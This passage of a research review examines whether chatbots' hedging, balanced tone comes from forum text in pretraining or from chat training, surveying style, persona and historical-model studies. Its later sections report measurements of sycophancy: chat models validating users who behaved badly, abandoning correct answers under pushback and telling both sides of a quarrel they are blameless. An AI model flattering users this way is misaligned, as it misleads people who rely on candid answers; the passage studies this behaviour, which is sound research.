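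Part of the gap between the two versions of Llama 3.1 may have little to do with tone, because on some texts the chat version failed completely and produced output with nearly the same scores whatever the genre. The comparison also covers only English, because neither davinci-002 nor Llama 3.1 wrote usable Czech, and the one remaining candidate, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text, had already been through preference training. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the collections of machine-written text, concludes that base models generally matched human style better, but that the models shared no single "AI language".

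Milička's team also tested how much a prompt alone can change a model's style. They gave GPT-3.5 either a short request to continue the text or the long, leaked instructions that ChatGPT used in November 2023. With the long instructions, its English style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short request. Some of what people recognised as ChatGPT's style at the time may therefore have come from the instructions that OpenAI placed at the start of each conversation.

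Both projects found that Llama's base models write more like people than its chat versions do, and that chat models lean towards informational prose. These results are evidence against the idea that pretraining gives a model one chat-like tone for every purpose. They also suggest that chat training makes models use a particular style even in texts where it doesn't belong. But both projects had models continue a text rather than answer a question, so they don't show what tone a base model would use in an answer. A base model that had learned to answer questions like a forum user might still continue a novel in the novel's own style.

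### A study that found no effect of chat training

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that chat training is not the cause of the "AI voice". The study covers 13 models and 24 features, including bullet points, headers, semicolons, hedges and phrases such as "delve into". Each model wrote 1,000 texts, and Mahapatra divided the rate of each feature in those texts by its rate in a sample of 100,000 documents from a pretraining corpus. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. The table shows the average ratio for the four models with both a base and a chat version.

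| Model | Base version | Chat version | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra wrongly concludes from this that chat training doesn't make the divergence worse. A high p-value means that chance could explain a difference, but the difference could still be real. In three of the four pairs, the chat version's average is more than twice the base version's, which is the direction the other two projects would lead us to expect.

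A few extreme features also dominate the averages. OLMo's chat version used headers about 2,100 times as often as its baseline, which contributes roughly 87 of the 104.6 in the table. But OLMo's baseline sample contained almost no headers in the Markdown format that chatbots use. The Pile, the baseline for the other models, had about 800 times as many. Measured against the Pile, the same OLMo texts would have used headers about 2.6 times as often as the baseline.

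The prompts are a further problem because all 15 ask for something like an essay, on subjects such as remote work or climate change, while the baseline is a sample of the whole corpus. If essays make up 2% of a corpus and "in conclusion" appears only in essays, a model that wrote essays exactly as people do would use the phrase $1 / 0.02 = 50$ times as often as it appears in the corpus. That is almost exactly the average ratio Mahapatra found for this phrase. Mahapatra recognises this effect, calls it "context shift" and treats it as a main cause of the AI voice, but essays written by people would show the same effect.

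Mahapatra's study tested whether a model's essays look like an average document, so it doesn't conflict with the other two, which tested whether a model keeps to the register of the text it is given.

One of its results does support the forum account, or at least the broader view that the tone comes from pretraining. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B began sentences with "However" eight times as often as the baseline, more than any other model in the study, including the chat models. "However" often introduces the other side of a question, so an essay prompt was apparently enough to produce some balanced-sounding language without chat training. But hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared at only 83% of the baseline rate, averaged over all 13 models.

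### What a few examples can do

People who think models inherit the chat tone from pretraining can accept from the Llama results that base models don't use the tone everywhere, and still argue that chat training merely selects it from what a base model can already do. LIMA, a 2023 paper about a model tuned on 1,000 examples, proposed a general version of this argument. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, and that chat training mainly teaches it which format to use with users.

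Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis on models that are now old. They had a chat model answer 1,000 requests. For each token in an answer, they gave the base version the request and the preceding text, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the chat model had chosen. For Llama 2 7B, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". The tokens that stated facts, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, were mostly ones that the base model would have chosen anyway.

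The 77.7% figure is easy to misread because the base model was always continuing the chat model's own words. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", any good predictor of text will continue in a similar tone. On its own, the base model would soon have diverged from the chat model's answer. If its first choice matched independently at each position, the chance of ten matches in a row would be $0.777^{10}$, or about 8%. In fact, the mismatches were concentrated near the start, where they most affect the rest of the answer.

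The tokens that chat training changed also count somewhat against the forum account. They include "However", which can introduce a second side, and "Remember", which can introduce a closing caveat, and both are part of the chat tone. The experiment supports the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining, but it suggests that a good part of the tone does not appear by default before chat training.

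Lin's team then tried to get the tone from base models without training them. Their method, URIAL, starts the prompt with a general description of a helpful assistant and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all, followed by the user's question. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and safety.

| Model and method | Average grade | Engagement | Words per answer |
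|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, question in a template | 2.90 | 3.09 | 162 |
| Llama 2 7B base, plain examples | 3.18 | 3.23 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.65 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.47 | 4.70 | 247 |
| Mistral 7B base, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.74 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 4.44 | 4.47 | 155 |

URIAL prompts a base model with a few example answers instead of training it further. With this method, the base version of Mistral scored higher than the chat version, and a single example was nearly enough for a larger Llama 2 model. This is good evidence that a base model can produce the chat tone.

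URIAL is poor evidence that the tone came from forums, because the researchers had rewritten its three examples to resemble ChatGPT's answers. Each example restated the question in a friendly way, gave details (in a numbered list where that suited the question) and ended with a short summary. The answer to a question about torturing a friend also included ethical disclaimers. The base model followed the style of whichever examples it was shown. When the researchers used plain examples instead, the same Llama model wrote answers less than half as long, and chatbot graders found them much less engaging. URIAL also adds a description of an assistant, so the examples may not account for the whole difference. The graders may have favoured answers that sounded like their own, although people who compared pairs of answers agreed with them 88% of the time.

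### Ability and default

The dispute turns on a difference between what a model can write and what it writes when nobody specifies a manner. A base model's response to a question can be split into the registers $r$ that might follow:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{context}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid r, \text{context}).$$

A model can write in the chat tone if it assigns chat-like answers a reasonable probability within some register. It has the tone by default only if that register is likely after a bare question, so a model can be capable of the tone but rarely use it. Suppose a base model gives the chat register a 2% probability after a bare question, and each example answer in the prompt is 20 times as likely in that register as in any other. Three examples multiply the odds of the chat register by $20^3 = 8{,}000$, from 2:98 to about 163:1. The model then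 answers in the chat tone 99.4% of the time, up from 2%.

URIAL shows that a base model can produce the chat tone when prompted with examples. The strong form of the Reddit voice claim, that forums are the main reason chat models sound as they do, requires base models to use that tone by default. If a base model uses it 2% of the time by default, whoever raises that to 99% by prompting or training has a better claim to have set the tone. URIAL's result also doesn't show that the model had the tone beforehand, because a base model can pick up an unfamiliar pattern from examples in its prompt.

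Lin's template comes closest to testing base models' default tone. It marks where the question ends and the answer begins, but gives no example of tone. Base models often strayed from the question or gave a less helpful answer, which fits the low grades in the first row of the table. But the engagement grade doesn't measure how often answers hedge or weigh two sides, and a dull answer can still be cautious and balanced. These base models probably didn't have the full chat tone by default, but the experiment doesn't show which parts they lacked.

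A later measure shows that chat training affects some prompts much more than others. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, compare the internal calculations of a chat model with those of its base version. A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds a list of numbers to a running total. At every layer, the researchers feed the same input to both versions. They count the base layer's output as the contribution of pretraining, and the difference between the two outputs as the contribution of chat training. Adding these up over all layers for the last token of the prompt gives two totals, $p$ and $f$, and the share due to chat training is

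$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert f \rVert}{\lVert p \rVert + \lVert f \rVert},$$

where the bars stand for the size of each total. If $p$ has size 4 and $f$ has size 1, the share is 20%.

The share was much lower for passages from OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training corpus, than for typical chatbot requests. This fits the idea that a chat model behaves more like its base version when its input looks like an ordinary web page. But TuCo doesn't measure tone, and a small internal change can have a large effect on a few important words.

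Nuti and colleagues also found effects beyond style. When they increased the contribution of chat training in Llama 2 13B by 25%, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the base version of Mistral, prompted with URIAL, correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, but the chat version said that it had not. Chat training thus changes more than the format of an answer, contrary to a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

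### Where the assistant character comes from

A more recent form of the inheritance view concerns the character a model adopts. A base model can write as a nurse, a pirate or an angry customer because it has learned to predict the words of all of them. Chat training may work by picking one such character, the helpful assistant, along with its way of speaking.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while writing. They subtracted the average activations for all the fully adopted roles from the average for the model's normal answers, which gave a direction in the model's internal space that they call the Assistant Axis. Reviewers, consultants and analysts are towards one end,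 near the default assistant, while bards, hermits and ghosts are towards the other.

Lu and colleagues tested whether this direction had a meaning before chat training by adding it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The models then more often described supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", they more often produced words like "friendly" and "helpful". The researchers conclude that the assistant character draws mainly on helpful human types already present in base models, and that chat training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

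This is again evidence of ability, since the researchers had to push the base models in that direction. It also doesn't show which texts the models learned a consultant's tone from. A patient adviser's tone could come from Stack Exchange, a self-help book or a medical practice's website. Still, the character doesn't resemble the popular image of a Reddit user. The traits nearest to Llama's default assistant included "patient" and "diplomatic", while "sarcastic", "petty" and "flippant" were among the furthest.

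The experiment may also help explain why chat models leave out personal testimony. When Qwen was pushed away from the assistant end of the axis, it often began to invent a life story. In the role of an economist, it answered a question about where it came from by describing its birth in São Paulo. Without the push, it named the company that developed it.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic fit such findings into a general theory in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and chat training selects and refines one of them. They say the idea is not new and list the blogger nostalgebraist among their predecessors. Nostalgebraist's 2025 essay *the void* argued that developers had described the assistant so thinly that models had to fill in much of the character themselves.

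The theory's proponents support it partly with traces of human writing in chatbots' answers. Asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human would. They also report that many of a model's internal representations survive chat training. In their account, representations of sarcasm or flattery are active when people in the pretraining text behave that way, and strengthening them makes the assistant behave the same way. They warn that such evidence could be lopsided, because the representations a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, expresses confidence that the theory describes an important part of how assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete.

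On this theory, forum writing matters because a model has to predict the words of the people in it. The same is true of novels, interviews and professional websites, so the theory gives forums no special importance. It also leaves the choice of character to chat training, so the tone could come from human writing and still be the developers' doing, if they selected it from the many tones the model had learned.

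### Base models that have read chatbot text

Some of the characters in recent pretraining data are chatbots. Marks and colleagues note that a model not trained to express emotion in a particular way would probably copy what is common in its pretraining text, especially the expressions of earlier AI assistants. A model could pick up hedging or balancing in the same way.

Milička and colleagues describe davinci-002 as the last model that had no training on text from earlier language models. They could not rule out such training for the Llama and Mistral base models. It might explain why Mahapatra found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, used "delve into" 178 times as often as the phrase appears in the Pile, a corpus from 2020. The essay prompts might also explain the difference, and the baseline rests on only about 18 occurrences in the Pile.

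Contamination from chatbot writing in the training data mainly weakens evidence that a recent base model has the chat tone. A finding that a recent base model lacks the tone is still informative, because the model could have learned it from that writing. The results on Llama 3 and 3.1 are mostly of this second kind. When they continued human texts, both base models stayed close to human style despite any chatbot writing in their training data.

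Older base models avoid the problem but are harder to test. Pythia 410M, which was trained only on the Pile, had the lowest average ratio of Mahapatra's 13 models, at 1.1. We would expect this if much of the AI voice came from chatbot text or chat training. But Pythia was also the smallest model in the study, and a model that small may drift from an essay prompt into ordinary web text, which would also bring its ratio close to the baseline.

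## Whether different training text gives a different tone

Pythia's low ratio in Mahapatra's study has more than one possible explanation. Comparisons of finished models often have this problem, because the models differ in size, pretraining text, example answers and raters. If researchers train two models in the same way on different text, they can attribute a difference in tone to the text.

Testing the Reddit voice claim by varying the training text would require two base models, one trained with forum text and one without, and the same chat training for both. In an invented example, the model with forum text uses 2.0 hedges per hundred words before chat training and 4.0 after it, while the model without forum text uses 3.8 after chat training. Forum text would then account for 0.2 hedges per hundred words and chat training for 2.0. If the strong form of the claim were true, removing the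 forum text would remove most of the hedges, even with the same chat training.

Removing forum text means either replacing it with other text or training on less. The most drastic experiments replace the whole web with old books and newspapers, which changes the topics, vocabulary and print quality along with the register. If the tone changed, any of these could be the reason. An unchanged tone would be more informative, because it would show that a model can acquire it without training on forums.

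### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a model with 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

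The twin scored higher on standard benchmarks. Leaving out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge, and the two models performed similarly in language understanding and numeracy. The team did not compare their tone.

Scanning errors make talkie's training text worse than the twin's. In a separate test, models learned 30% as efficiently from machine-transcribed old texts as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Some later text also got into the corpus, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such text can come from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books, so it probably contains little forum writing.

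Levine and colleagues made their own chat examples because existing ones would have introduced modern style. They turned etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works into pairs of requests and answers for instruction tuning. In the next stage, preference training, talkie answered varied synthetic requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on requests kept out of training. A last round of instruction tuning used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

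After preference training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie was "speaking in listicles", or articles in the form of lists. The team gives this as an example of how AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

This supports the rival account, because talkie had read almost nothing from the web but picked up the typical chatbot habit of writing lists when Claude judged its answers. Claude only rated answers at this stage, so talkie could already write lists. Cookbooks and manuals contain many lists, and preference training could have made talkie write them much more often.

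A defender of the forum account could reply that Claude was itself trained on web text, including Reddit posts if Reddit's lawsuit is right, so the habit of writing lists could have passed from forums to Claude and from Claude to talkie. Levine and colleagues similarly say that modern models are all closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or through other models' text. Talkie's chat version is therefore not completely free of forum influence.

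The remark about listicles is also only an observation, since the team did not report how often the model used lists before and after preference training. A list also need not explain, balance or hedge anything (a list of ingredients doesn't), and the team did not report whether the model did more of these after the training.

The twin can't yet fill this gap. The project's page (talkie-lm) on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists a chat version of talkie but only a base version of the twin. Someone would have to give the twin the same chat training before comparing how the two answer questions.

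The few published examples of talkie's answers suggest that it sounds more assured than a modern chatbot. The blogger Willison (2026) asked it for an SVG (a drawing written as code) of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie replied, without expressing any doubt, that someone had generated one in 1860, inspired by sightings of pelicans "fishing on horseback" beside the Rhine. However, this is only one answer, to a question that no one in 1930 could have understood.

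The historian Benjamin Breen, who tried talkie before its release, thinks chat training strongly affected its tone. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), he writes that the base model contains a lot of knowledge about the 1920s, but the chat version sounds closer to late Victorian parlour conversation. He attributes this to the etiquette manuals used in chat training, one of which dates from 1859. He also suggests training the same base model on other example texts, such as the records of London's Old Bailey court, and expects this to produce a totally different voice.

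Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest models of its kind.

### The model from 1913

Another project did more to keep modern language out of chat training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model described in *A Language Model from 1913*. Its training text contains 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries.

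TypewriterLM had instruction tuning but no preference training. Each example answer could contain only words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". One version used 1,030 examples and another used about 288,000.

The rule controls vocabulary, but the answers could still have a modern tone. For the smaller set, a language model ranked the candidate answers by quality, and the researchers kept the best. If that model ranked careful explanations higher, TypewriterLM would have been trained on more of them. The permitted function words also include auxiliary verbs, so an answer could presumably contain "may" or "might" even if the original author had not hedged.

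Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a model less than half its size trained on pre-1900 text. Modern language models had written GPT-1900's example answers with no limit on vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini judged both models' answers to 376 requests. It preferred GPT-1900's answers 53.5% of the time against the TypewriterLM version with fewer examples, and 58% of the time against the other version. The researchers did not measure tone. GPT-4o-mini may have preferred answers that sounded more like a chatbot's, but the vocabulary limit may also have made TypewriterLM's answers less useful.

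Researchers have shown that pretraining text affects which style a model expects. They used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They had Claude rewrite about 2,000 of its questions in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for a modern Qwen model but rose from 36% to 40% for TypewriterLM. Talkie's score barely changed. The rewriting altered the settings of the scenes as well as the prose, so style may not explain the whole effect.

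### How firmly pretraining fixes a style

If pretraining fixed a model's style, a model trained on the modern web could not write like an author from 1910. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* with GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024. They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. They gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

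A classifier then estimated when each continuation was written. To compare the spread of these dates with the spread for real passages, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of real and machine-written passages with estimated date $i$. The result is 0 if the two spreads are identical. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914 but 0.310 for GPT-4o, whose continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose. Giving GPT-4o 20 example passages instead of one did not help.

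The researchers tentatively concluded that a model may need pretraining on period prose. But GPT-4o had been through chat training and GPT-1914 had not, and Reinhart's team found that chat versions of Llama 3 matched a text's style less closely than base versions did. Chat training could therefore explain part of the gap.

Further training changed the style quickly. After training on about 2,000 period passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a divergence of only 0.002. Experts could still often tell the difference in another test, which asked them to pick the answer from a real period source out of four answers to the same question. They chose the real one 56% of the time, an answer from a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on about 200 passages 30% of the time, and an answer from GPT-4o 10% of the time. The questions covered topics that people now understand differently, such as the cause of beriberi,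 so the experts could have recognized the models' answers by their knowledge as well as their style.

In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues followed this with a benchmark of 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. It includes the most tightly controlled comparison of talkie and its twin. Each question tested which of several answers a model gave the highest probability. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the base version of talkie gave the highest probability to the period author's words 39.5% of the time, and the twin 18.2%. On questions that called for a short passage suited to a particular context, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. The two models have the same design and used the same amount of computation, so the difference must come from their pretraining text.

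A small amount of later training had an even larger effect on the missing-phrase questions. A modern Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 8.6% to 36.2% after further training on 119 old books. These contained about 15 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of talkie's corpus. But the model reached only 14.9% on the short-passage questions. If forum writing works similarly, a small amount near the end of training could affect a model's style more than its share of the whole corpus suggests.

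The researchers also had models write their own answers and scored how well the style matched the target date. A classifier estimated the date of each answer, and they ranked its error among the errors it made on real passages of similar age and length. If a model wrote just like period authors, its answers would spread evenly over these ranks. The score is

$$f = 100\left(1 - \frac{\max(0,\, W - W_0)}{0.5 - W_0}\right),$$

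where $W$ is the distance of the model's ranks from an even spread and $W_0$ is the distance that real passages show by chance. With $W = 0.08$ and $W_0 = 0.02$, for example, the score is 87.5. The authenticity score in the table uses the same method with a different classifier, which separates human writing from machine imitations.

| Model | Date score | Average error in years | Authenticity score |
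|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base version | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| talkie, chat version | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with period examples | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

A positive error means that the writing seemed too modern. GPT-6 Astra matched the target dates better than talkie did, though it was given only a description of the context. Learning from the web therefore doesn't limit a model to the web's styles, and the earlier failure of prompting was specific to older models such as GPT-4o. This weakens the argument that chat models sound like forums because they can't write differently. But the benchmark tests whether a model can adopt a style on request, so it doesn't explain why the chat tone is the default.

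Talkie's writing seemed about 30 years too modern before chat training and 13 years too modern after it. This agrees with Breen's impression that the etiquette manuals made Talkie sound older. But the model also had trouble following the questions before chat training, which may account for some of the change.

The authenticity scores suggest that talkie sounded like a machine both before and after chat training, although it had learned from almost no forum text. Some of what makes machine writing recognisable may therefore come from neither forum text nor chat training. But Underwood and Qiu's team advise giving this score little weight because further training improves it so easily; 340 examples were enough for GPT-4.1. The classifier had also learned partly from talkie's own imitations, and it doesn't measure explaining, balancing or hedging.

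The benchmark includes two explanations of what causes blood to flow. A modern model wrote, "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation," while a medical textbook from 1888 has, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." Only "primary driver" leaves room for other causes, a difference that a count of hedging words would probably not capture.

Weighing both sides of a question was common enough before the web. In another of the benchmark's sources, a US Army engineer writing in 1861 compares the merits of new rifled guns and older smooth-bore ones for coastal defence. A model could learn to explain and to weigh both sides from books like these without reading any forum posts, though it might learn to hedge less. A few examples can't show how often old books do these things.

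### Training on one register at a time

The training text of historical models leaves out the whole web, not just forums. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating forum writing in *Register Always Matters*. They used a classifier to sort English web pages by register and trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of 12 categories, including discussion forums, how-to instructions, news, opinion and song lyrics. Most of the models were trained on 100 billion tokens.

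The researchers then tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On average, the forum model did worse than the models trained on instructions, descriptions or opinion, and somewhat better than the news model. A model trained on a random mixture of web pages did better than almost all the models trained on one register, and some chosen combinations of registers did better still.

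Two of the combinations can be compared to test the effect of adding forum data. The first model was trained on equal parts of five kinds of text, including instructions, descriptions, opinion and narrative. The second had forum discussion as a sixth equal part, so forums made up about 17% of its data. Its average accuracy was noticeably lower. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the forum pages may have lowered accuracy themselves, or they may just have displaced more useful text.

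The finding by Myntti and colleagues seems to conflict with the success of the DCLM filter, which raises both the share of forum text and benchmark scores. But they used a broad sample of forum pages, while the filter selects particular threads. Wettig's team found that most of the filter's benefit came from selecting documents within each category.

As in the tests of the DCLM filter, accuracy doesn't measure tone, so the forum model could have been the most cautious of the 12 or the bluntest. These were also base models, so the results don't show whether a difference in tone would remain after chat training. None of these experiments measures how adding or removing forum text in the training data changes the tone of the resulting chat model.

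## Whether flattery comes from forum writing

Flattery is easier to trace than the chat tone as a whole, because researchers have measured it at each stage of training and compared models' answers with those on Reddit. Most of this evidence goes against the anonymous blog post that blames Reddit's users for chatbots' soothing agreeableness.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this makes its answers less accurate or candid. It takes at least three forms. A model may agree with a user's opinion, telling a socialist that taxes are too low and a libertarian that they are too high. It may give up a correct answer because the user objects. Or it may protect the user's self-image, such as by reassuring someone who has treated a friend badly.

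A model can flatter users in one way without doing so in others. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash protected users' self-image least of 11 chat models, while GPT-4o did so often. In an earlier test, however, Gemini 1.5 Flash had given in to objections more than GPT-4o. Giving in isn't always a fault, since the user may be right, but Sinha (2026) showed in *SycoBench-600* that a model willing to change its answers doesn't necessarily change the right ones.

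### Chatbots compared with Reddit's verdicts

ELEPHANT is a benchmark for the third behaviour. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect face by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. The benchmark checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, whether it is indirect (hedging or only making suggestions), and whether it accepts the user's framing of the situation. GPT-4o judges each reply, and the score for each behaviour is

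$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right),$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $s$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. A model that validates 72% of users when people validate 22% scores 0.50.

One set of prompts contains 3,027 requests for advice, each with a human-written answer. Another contains 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and used the top-voted comment on each as the human answer. The table shows the averages for the 11 models, which they tested between March and September 2025.

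| Behaviour | Models, general advice | People, general advice | Models' excess over top Reddit comments, blamed posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates feelings | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Is indirect | 84% | 21% | 57 points |
| Accepts framing | 88% | 60% | 34 points |

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives a typical case. A poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. A Reddit user replied that the lack of bins was deliberate, since the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home and bins can attract vermin. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

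A model trained to imitate these top comments should flatter less than chat models do. But the comparison exaggerates how blunt Reddit is, because users of r/AmITheAsshole come to pass judgement and the researchers chose posts where the judgement went against the author. Still, people were also far less validating than the models when giving general advice, where the researchers had made no such selection.

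The models differed widely too. On posts whose writers were blamed, Gemini 1.5 Flash validated about as rarely as the Reddit comments did, while GPT-4o's rate was 76 points higher than the comments'. Forum text common to both models can't easily explain a gap that large.

The benchmark also tests whether a model sides with whoever tells the story. GPT-4o rewrote 1,591 posts from the point of view of the person in the wrong, and each model judged both versions. On average, the models told both parties they were not at fault in 48% of pairs. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini to 68% for a small Llama 3 model, with GPT-5 at 22%.

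### Whether a hedged answer is a form of flattery

ELEPHANT counts indirect advice as sycophantic, so a hedged and balanced reply scores as partly sycophantic by definition. The chat model's washing machine answer might well count as indirect because of the phrase "it could be worth checking that too", even though the rubber seal has no bearing on the user's self-image.

The definition makes sense in some of the benchmark's cases. One poster had spent almost two months asking out a woman who kept dodging the question. The top Reddit comment told him that a person who doesn't say yes has said no. A Llama 4 model's reply offered a "neutral and empathetic perspective" and began its verdict with "Not necessarily". This vague answer shields the poster from something he needs to hear.

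But uncertainty is reasonable when a model has only one side of a quarrel. Tact can also make advice more effective. *Social Sycophancy* itself cites research showing that people are more likely to take polite advice than harsh commands. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. In its test, GPT-5.6-Luna wrote cold replies designed to score low on sycophancy. They passed ELEPHANT, but most failed FIGS's check for an appropriate amount of validation.

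Comparing a model's answers to both sides of a conflict doesn't reliably distinguish flattery from caution. If both parties are told they did nothing wrong, the answers contradict each other, but hedged answers to both may reflect general caution.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that hedging and taking the user's side are separate behaviors. They used preference training to make a small Llama 3 model less indirect. On general advice, the model had replied indirectly 73 percentage points more often than people did, and after training it did so 4 points less often. Its excess of validation over people's fell from 59 points to 6. Although it had lost much of the chat tone, it still told both parties to a conflict that they were not at fault in 75% of pairs, compared with 68% before training.

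Balancing perspectives can even reduce flattery. When the researchers told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives, its excess acceptance of users' framing fell from 34 points to 16 on posts whose authors were blamed. Indirectness is therefore best treated as a measure of the chat tone, and it becomes flattery only when the facts call for a plain answer.

### When sycophancy appears in training

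*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured all three behaviours in open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

To test whether a model would give up correct answers, the researchers asked it 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions. When it was right, they told it that a wrong answer was correct, sometimes adding a claim of expertise, a false explanation or an invented citation. The score is the share of these challenges that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Each opinion prompt described a person's background and views, then asked a question with two possible answers. A model that ignored the views would side with the person about half the time. For self-image, the researchers averaged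 four of ELEPHANT's measures without subtracting the human rate.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
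| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of a model's sycophancy comes from pretraining and instruction tuning, and that preference training is secondary.

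The high scores of base models in the first two tests may not reflect flattery. In the test of correct answers, half of the challenges to base models ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which strongly imply that a different answer should follow. In the opinion test, a base model reads a first-person account of someone's views, then a question, then "Answer:". The natural continuation is the answer that person would give, and a model could learn to write it from any text in which people hold consistent opinions.

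Measuring parts of the behaviour separately shows which ones instruction tuning changes. The pattern is clearest for self-image, where OLMo 3 goes from 52.9% to 83.9% at instruction tuning and changes little afterwards.

| OLMo 3 | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates, general advice | 47% | 84% | 90% | 89% | 19% |
| Is indirect, general advice | 59% | 89% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
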